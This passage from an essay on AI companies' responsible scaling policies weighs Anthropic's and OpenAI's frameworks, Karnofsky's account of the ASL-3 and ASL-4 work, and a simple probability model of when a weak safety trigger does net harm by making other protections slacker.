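OpenAI's account is similar. As its models approached the High threshold for biology in June 2025, OpenAI set out plans to strengthen safeguards, expand testing, work with outside experts and add security controls. Anthropic also credits its policy with encouraging other companies to adopt broadly similar frameworks, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did within a few months.

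These are companies' accounts of their own success, and Karnofsky helped design the policy he is praising. But he also reports failures, which makes his account more credible. He isn't sure the jailbreak work was worth all the effort, and he worries that the focus on protecting weights led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security.

ASL-4 is the most informative failure. Karnofsky writes that work on it lacked the urgency of the work on ASL-3 because the new goals were daunting and abstract. Staff could either attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail or make small improvements and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. He concludes that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. OpenAI's delay in defining its Critical safeguards fits that conclusion.

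### When a weak trigger is worse than none

A weak trigger could do more harm than good if it made governments, investors or the public less careful. Let *c* be the chance that the trigger prevents a given harm, and *g* the chance that something else, such as regulation, would have prevented it if there had been no trigger. If people relax because the trigger exists, *g* falls to *h*. Assuming the two protections work independently, the trigger is worth having when

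(1 − *c*)(1 − *h*) < 1 − *g*.

If other protections would have worked 30 percent of the time, the trigger that works 19 percent of the time does net harm only when it reduces their success rate to below about 14 percent, less than half the original rate. If the trigger works only 5 percent of the time, a fall from 30 to 26 percent is enough. The argument is therefore strongest against policies that do almost nothing.

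People relied on Anthropic's policy. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that in almost every conversation on the subject, Anthropic employees presented the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critique of the 2026 change, examines how far the company benefited from people's reactions to promises it later abandoned. Williams and Freund note that some people have lost trust in Anthropic's commitments as a result.

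None of this shows that the policy displaced a stronger protection. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* predicted instead that such policies would help bring about effective regulation. California, New York and the European Union have since required companies to publish frameworks. Karnofsky thinks lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. But he conceded in February 2026 that regulation hadn't come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause in certain circumstances. Company policies may have made weak laws easier to pass and strong ones seem less necessary, but nobody can observe what governments would have done without them.

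A policy is most likely to mislead people when it sounds stronger than it is. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) compares what OpenAI's document claims with what it permits, and criticises the chief executive's power to override safety recommendations. OpenAI's conduct over Astra shows that a company may do more than its policy guarantees. But people who rely on the policy need to know which protections are promises and which depend on the judgement of whoever is in charge, and companies can easily tell them.
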